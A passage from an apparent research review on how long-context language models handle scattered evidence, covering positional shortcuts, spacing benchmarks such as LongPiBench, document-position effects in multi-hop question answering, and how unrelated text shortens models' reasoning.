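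Shuffling whole documents takes less work. *eTracer* (2026) describes a system that finds source sentences supporting or contradicting a statement. Its F1 score for finding these sentences rose from 76.4 to 79.6 after training on shuffled document orders. The gain was larger for contradictions, where the model has to compare more sentences. But the expanded training set was 11 times as large and also included versions with some kinds of sentence filtered out, so shuffling may not account for the whole gain. Testing the system with the documents in a fixed and then a changed order would show directly whether training had removed the positional shortcut.

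*LongCrafter* (2026) tested something closer to this. It fine-tuned two language models on synthetic questions about long texts, then placed the relevant document at position 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 among 20 documents. At every position, these models gave the relevant text more attention than models trained on other datasets did. Attention alone doesn't prove that a model used the text, but these models' answers also depended less on where the document was.

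## Do current language models depend on the distance between pieces of evidence?

Language models still answer somewhat less accurately when the evidence for a question is scattered through a long input, but the effect looks small in the newest models tested. In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) found a loss of about one percentage point for four models from 2026. This loss doesn't show that a model uses a positional shortcut, because a model can fail to connect distant facts without using position to choose an answer.

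### What the 2020 test means for chat models

Chat models get the earlier answers as plain text, without a previous-answer marker, so the shortcut that FlowQA and BERT learned on QuAC is not available in the same form. A chat model could still do something similar by finding the words of the last answer in the passage and choosing the text that follows them. It is less likely to learn this, though, because it normally lacks the specialised training of the QuAC models, which used thousands of conversations in which the next answer was usually close to the previous one.

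The original test could easily miss this version of the shortcut. Suppose the last answer was "Maria Lund opened a small bakery in Bergen" and the next question is "What did she sell?" In the altered passage, the bakery sentence appears twice in a row. A model that picks the sentence after the first copy chooses the second copy and gets the question wrong. But a model that picks the sentence after the second copy chooses "She sold rye bread and cinnamon buns" and gets it right. A steady score would therefore not rule out the shortcut. Inserting a different sentence between the two answers avoids this problem, because the earlier answer then appears only once.

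A tester could also keep the passage the same and change the earlier question. For example, they could ask what finally happened to the shop, either just after a question about the move to Oslo or just after one about the opening in Bergen. The passage is the same both times, so its length can't explain a difference in the results. If the model did better after the question about Oslo, one possible reason is that the two answers are close together in the passage. Another is that neighbouring sentences are often about related things, so the tester would need passages whose sentences can be reordered without changing their meaning.

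No one seems to have published a rerun of the repeated-text test on a recent language model. The closest experiment, *Asking Again and Again* (2024), repeated the question instead of the passage. When GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 had the source text, including the question three or five times in the prompt changed their accuracy by at most 3 points on three question sets. This result doesn't show whether the models depend on the distance between answers, because repeating the question leaves that distance unchanged.

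### Failing to connect facts is not a positional shortcut

Most recent studies of spacing measure the distance between the facts needed to answer a single question, not the distance between the answers to consecutive questions.

Suppose someone asks which city Lund's shop was in when the fire destroyed it. The reader has to combine the sentence about the move to Oslo with the sentence about the fire. If 3,000 words separate the two, a model may overlook the move and answer "Bergen", or reply that the passage doesn't name the city. In either case, the model has failed to find or connect the facts, but it has not chosen any text because of where that text appears.

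Questions that need two facts are harder than questions that need one, even in tests that don't vary the distance between the facts. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) counted a reply as correct only if both the answer and the supporting evidence were right. On questions that needed one fact, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100 percent at every length up to a million characters, and GPT-4.1 scored 81 percent at a million. Models that did very well with one fact lost more accuracy when they had to combine two, although one of them still scored 93 percent at a million characters.

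### Ten items in one long input

*Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced LongPiBench, a set of tests for measuring how the spacing between relevant items affects models. The researchers placed ten relevant items in an input of about 32,000 tokens. The model had to find matching rows in a large table, find Wikipedia passages relevant to a question, or write a short program using a long manual of functions.

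The total length and the irrelevant text stay the same, and only the arrangement changes. There are 16 levels of spacing, from all ten items side by side to an even spread over the whole input. The distance between neighbouring items is

distance = L / (n − 1) × (l − 1) / (N − 1),

where L is the length of the input, n the number of relevant items, l the level and N the number of levels. At level 4, for example, the distance is 32,000 / 9 × 3 / 15, or about 711 tokens. It is zero at level 1 and about 3,556 tokens at level 16. In a separate series, Tian and colleagues kept the ten items together and moved the whole group from the beginning of the input to the end.

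Researchers tested nine models from 2024, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and four sizes of Qwen2.5. When the items moved as a group, the smallest Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, did much worse with the group in the middle of the input. This weakness largely disappeared in the 14-billion-parameter version. Size helped much less when the items moved apart. As the distance grew, the number of table rows found by even the largest models fell, sharply at first and then more slowly.

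Only the three commercial models were tested on the programming task, and their scores fluctuated by 20 to 30 percent as the spacing changed. The small number of problems weakens this evidence. LongPiBench rearranges the same 15 to 20 original problems per task for each level, so different results on four to six problems could produce a swing that large.

The drop on the retrieval tasks is more convincing, because those tasks give credit for each item found. Tian and colleagues also randomised where the first item appeared. A tight group in a random place and an even spread both put items in every part of the input about equally often, so the difference in results can't easily be explained by the model using some regions worse than others. A program, however, may need several items at once, and an even spread always puts some of them in the region that the model uses worst.

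On the table task, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B did much better when the question came before the table, or both before and after it, than when the question came only at the end. This is expected of models that process text from left to right.

### Distance or a badly placed document?

*Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (Baker, Raut and colleagues, 2024) studied questions that need facts from two to four documents. The researchers used 11,200 questions from three datasets and gave the model 20 documents with each question, including the ones it needed. There are 190 ways to place two documents among 20 positions and 4,845 ways to place four, so they tested only some of the arrangements. In five arrangements the needed documents were next to each other, and in three or four others they were separated by irrelevant documents.

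GPT-3.5 and MPT-7B, both from 2023, were generally more accurate when the needed documents were next to each other. Asking these models to reason step by step, with worked examples, usually raised their accuracy but did not remove the differences between arrangements. Replacing the documents with short summaries reduced these differences but also lowered overall accuracy, probably because the summaries left out needed facts.

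The arrangements differed in both the documents' positions and the distance between them, so the average scores can't fully separate the two effects. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) tried to separate them in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*. They used 18 documents, two of which contained the evidence, and divided the input into a beginning, middle and end of six documents each. The main tests covered five models from 2024 and 2025 with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

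Within one region, moving the two documents from one to five places apart usually changed accuracy by no more than about 3 points. Moving both to a different region changed it more. On MuSiQue, one of the datasets Baker and colleagues used, accuracy differed by an average of 8.31 points between regions and 1.87 points within them. The largest difference between regions was 14.75 points, for Ministral-8B.

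Zhang, Meng and Collier conclude that the worst-placed document determines the result, which they call the "Weakest Link Effect". This can be checked against their scores for Qwen2.5-14B on MuSiQue, which were 35.67 percent with both documents at the beginning, 28.15 with both in the middle and 27.61 with both at the end. The table compares these scores with those for documents in different regions.

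| Regions of the two documents | Places apart | Accuracy (%) | Average of the two regions' scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning and middle | 6 | 30.12 | 31.91 |
| Beginning and end | 12 | 29.12 | 31.64 |
| Middle and end | 6 | 27.66 | 27.88 |

Accuracy is below the average in every row but stays above the weaker region's score, so "weakest link" is somewhat too strong. Distance doesn't explain the pattern well, because the documents are six places apart in both the top and bottom rows, yet accuracy is 1.8 points below the average in one and only 0.2 points below in the other. The shortfall is larger where the two regions' scores differ more.

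This result doesn't refute LongPiBench, because the inputs were much shorter. Baker counts an average of 85 words per MuSiQue document, so 18 documents total about 1,500 words. Within one region, the two documents were at most a few hundred words apart, whereas neighbouring items at LongPiBench's widest spacing are thousands of tokens apart.

Zhang, Meng and Collier also told the models which two documents contained the answer. This raised accuracy on MuSiQue by 4.83 to 11.49 points when the evidence was at the end of the input. Many of the errors therefore came from overlooking a document rather than being unable to combine the facts. As the researchers point out, the instruction also reduced the search from 18 documents to two, so it may have made the reasoning easier.

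Reasoning before answering helped even more. In its thinking mode, Qwen3-8B did at least as well with all 18 documents as with only the two it needed. On one dataset, thinking mode produced about six times as much output as answering directly.

### Gaps between pages

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compared distance in pages with difference in meaning, which the researchers measured by turning each page into a vector and comparing the vectors. Of the paper's questions about a collection of 800 PDF documents, 186 need evidence from more than one page of the same document. The analysis covered five models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

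Accuracy had almost no relation to the number of pages between the pieces of evidence (correlation −0.06) and a stronger one to their difference in meaning (−0.26). Squaring these correlations shows that page distance accounts for about 0.4 percent of the variation in accuracy and difference in meaning for about 7 percent. Accuracy was 72.4 percent when the pages were most similar in meaning and 34.8 percent when they were least similar. However, the 34.8 percent figure comes from only 23 questions, and the decline was uneven, with accuracy rising from 56.9 to 64.0 percent between two of the middle groups.

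This is weak evidence about distance inside a model's input, because these systems search for pages instead of receiving the whole document. Two pages that are 40 pages apart in the document can appear next to each other in the search results. Difference in meaning affects a search more than distance does, because a query that finds one page may miss another on a different subject.

*DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 general-purpose models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on whole documents averaging 51 pages. Accuracy dropped substantially as the gaps between evidence pages grew, and as the evidence fell into more clusters. But the study did not move any pages, so distance itself may not have caused the drop. Large gaps can occur only in long documents, and the questions with scattered evidence may have been harder for other reasons.

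Another of their experiments suggests that finding scattered pages is a minor problem for a strong model. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct evidence pages raised its accuracy by only 4.1 points, from about 70 percent. Qwen3-VL-235B, a weaker model, gained 11.6 points. Giving the models the relevant facts as text produced the largest gains, because they often misread tables, charts and other parts of a page.

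### Spacing tests on models from 2026

Qin and colleagues provide the most recent figures on spacing. They collected 6,550 questions about real texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, and tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B. Their measure of how scattered the evidence is, called dispersion, is

dispersion = irrelevant tokens between the first and last pieces of evidence / all irrelevant tokens.

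Suppose a text of 100,000 tokens contains two pieces of evidence, each 500 tokens long, with 29,700 tokens between them. The other 99,000 tokens are irrelevant, so the dispersion is 29,700 / 99,000, or 0.3. The measure depends only on the outermost pieces, so evidence in two clusters at opposite ends of the text scores 1, the same as evidence spread evenly over the whole text.

Qin and colleagues then estimated how accuracy changes with dispersion when length, the amount of evidence and the number of reasoning steps stay the same. For each factor, they compared questions one quarter and three quarters of the way up the factor's range within a task.

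| What increases | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Dispersion of the evidence | −1.10 |
| Length of the text | −1.66 |
| Number of dependent reasoning steps | −1.60 |
| Share of the text that is evidence | −2.14 |

Performance also fell more with extra length when the evidence was scattered. The same increase in length went with a loss of 2.01 points for scattered evidence and 1.13 points for clustered evidence. Qin and colleagues call the decline with scattered evidence sharp, but it was less than a point larger than the decline with clustered evidence.

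These results are associations, as the researchers acknowledge, because they compared different questions instead of moving the evidence within one text. The models also had to reason step by step, which may have reduced the effect. The test did not include the largest models of the time, such as GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. Still, the difference was about a point on inputs this long, so gaps of a few sentences are unlikely to cause the tested models much trouble.

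In a long conversation, the distance between the evidence and the current question may also matter. Du and colleagues varied this distance in their experiments with filler. *BioMem* (2026) varied it for two memory systems, which store earlier conversations and search them when a new question arrives. It moved irrelevant conversations while keeping the total length fixed.

One system, A-MEM, scored above 81 percent when the evidence was up to 26,000 tokens back and 76.7 percent at the greatest distance, up to 42,000 tokens. The other, LightMem, showed no consistent trend with distance. A-MEM's score depended much more on whether its search found all the necessary evidence, averaging 89.7 when it did and 43.2 when it didn't.

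### Unrelated text can shorten a model's reasoning

Models that reason before answering seem to handle scattered evidence better, but added text can make them reason less. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five such models 400 olympiad mathematics problems, once alone and once after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays. Each problem stayed in one piece, so the experiment did not test the effect of distance between pieces of evidence.

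| Model | Accuracy, problem alone (%) | Accuracy after Shakespeare (%) | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | −32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | −51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | −21% |

A model can reason much less and still answer about as accurately. Gemini 3 Flash shortened its reasoning by 74 percent, the largest cut in the study, when it answered science questions after an unrelated earlier question in the same chat, and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On the same science questions, the Shakespeare text shortened gpt-oss-120b's reasoning by 66 percent and lowered its accuracy from 78.3 to 57.6 percent.

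The models mainly cut back on checking their work. In an analysis of Qwen3-32B on easier mathematics problems, adding the Shakespeare text shortened the reasoning before the first possible answer by 12 percent and the reasoning after it by 36 percent. To test whether the added text caused this, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from finished reasoning and had the model continue from there. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21 percent of cases with no added text in the prompt, and in 46 percent with 16,000 added tokens. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the difference came from the prompt.

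Longer reasoning did not fully solve the problem. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Olmo 3 7B, on examples that included irrelevant text, and adding such text to the test then shortened its reasoning only slightly. But its accuracy fell from 96.1 to 89.8 percent after 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation. Added text must therefore also harm these models in some way other than by shortening their reasoning.

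Adding only a few hundred tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18 percent on the easier problems. A repeated-text test can add that many tokens to a CoQA passage, so it could lower a reasoning model's score even if distance has no effect. Researchers who test such models should therefore record reasoning length as well as score.
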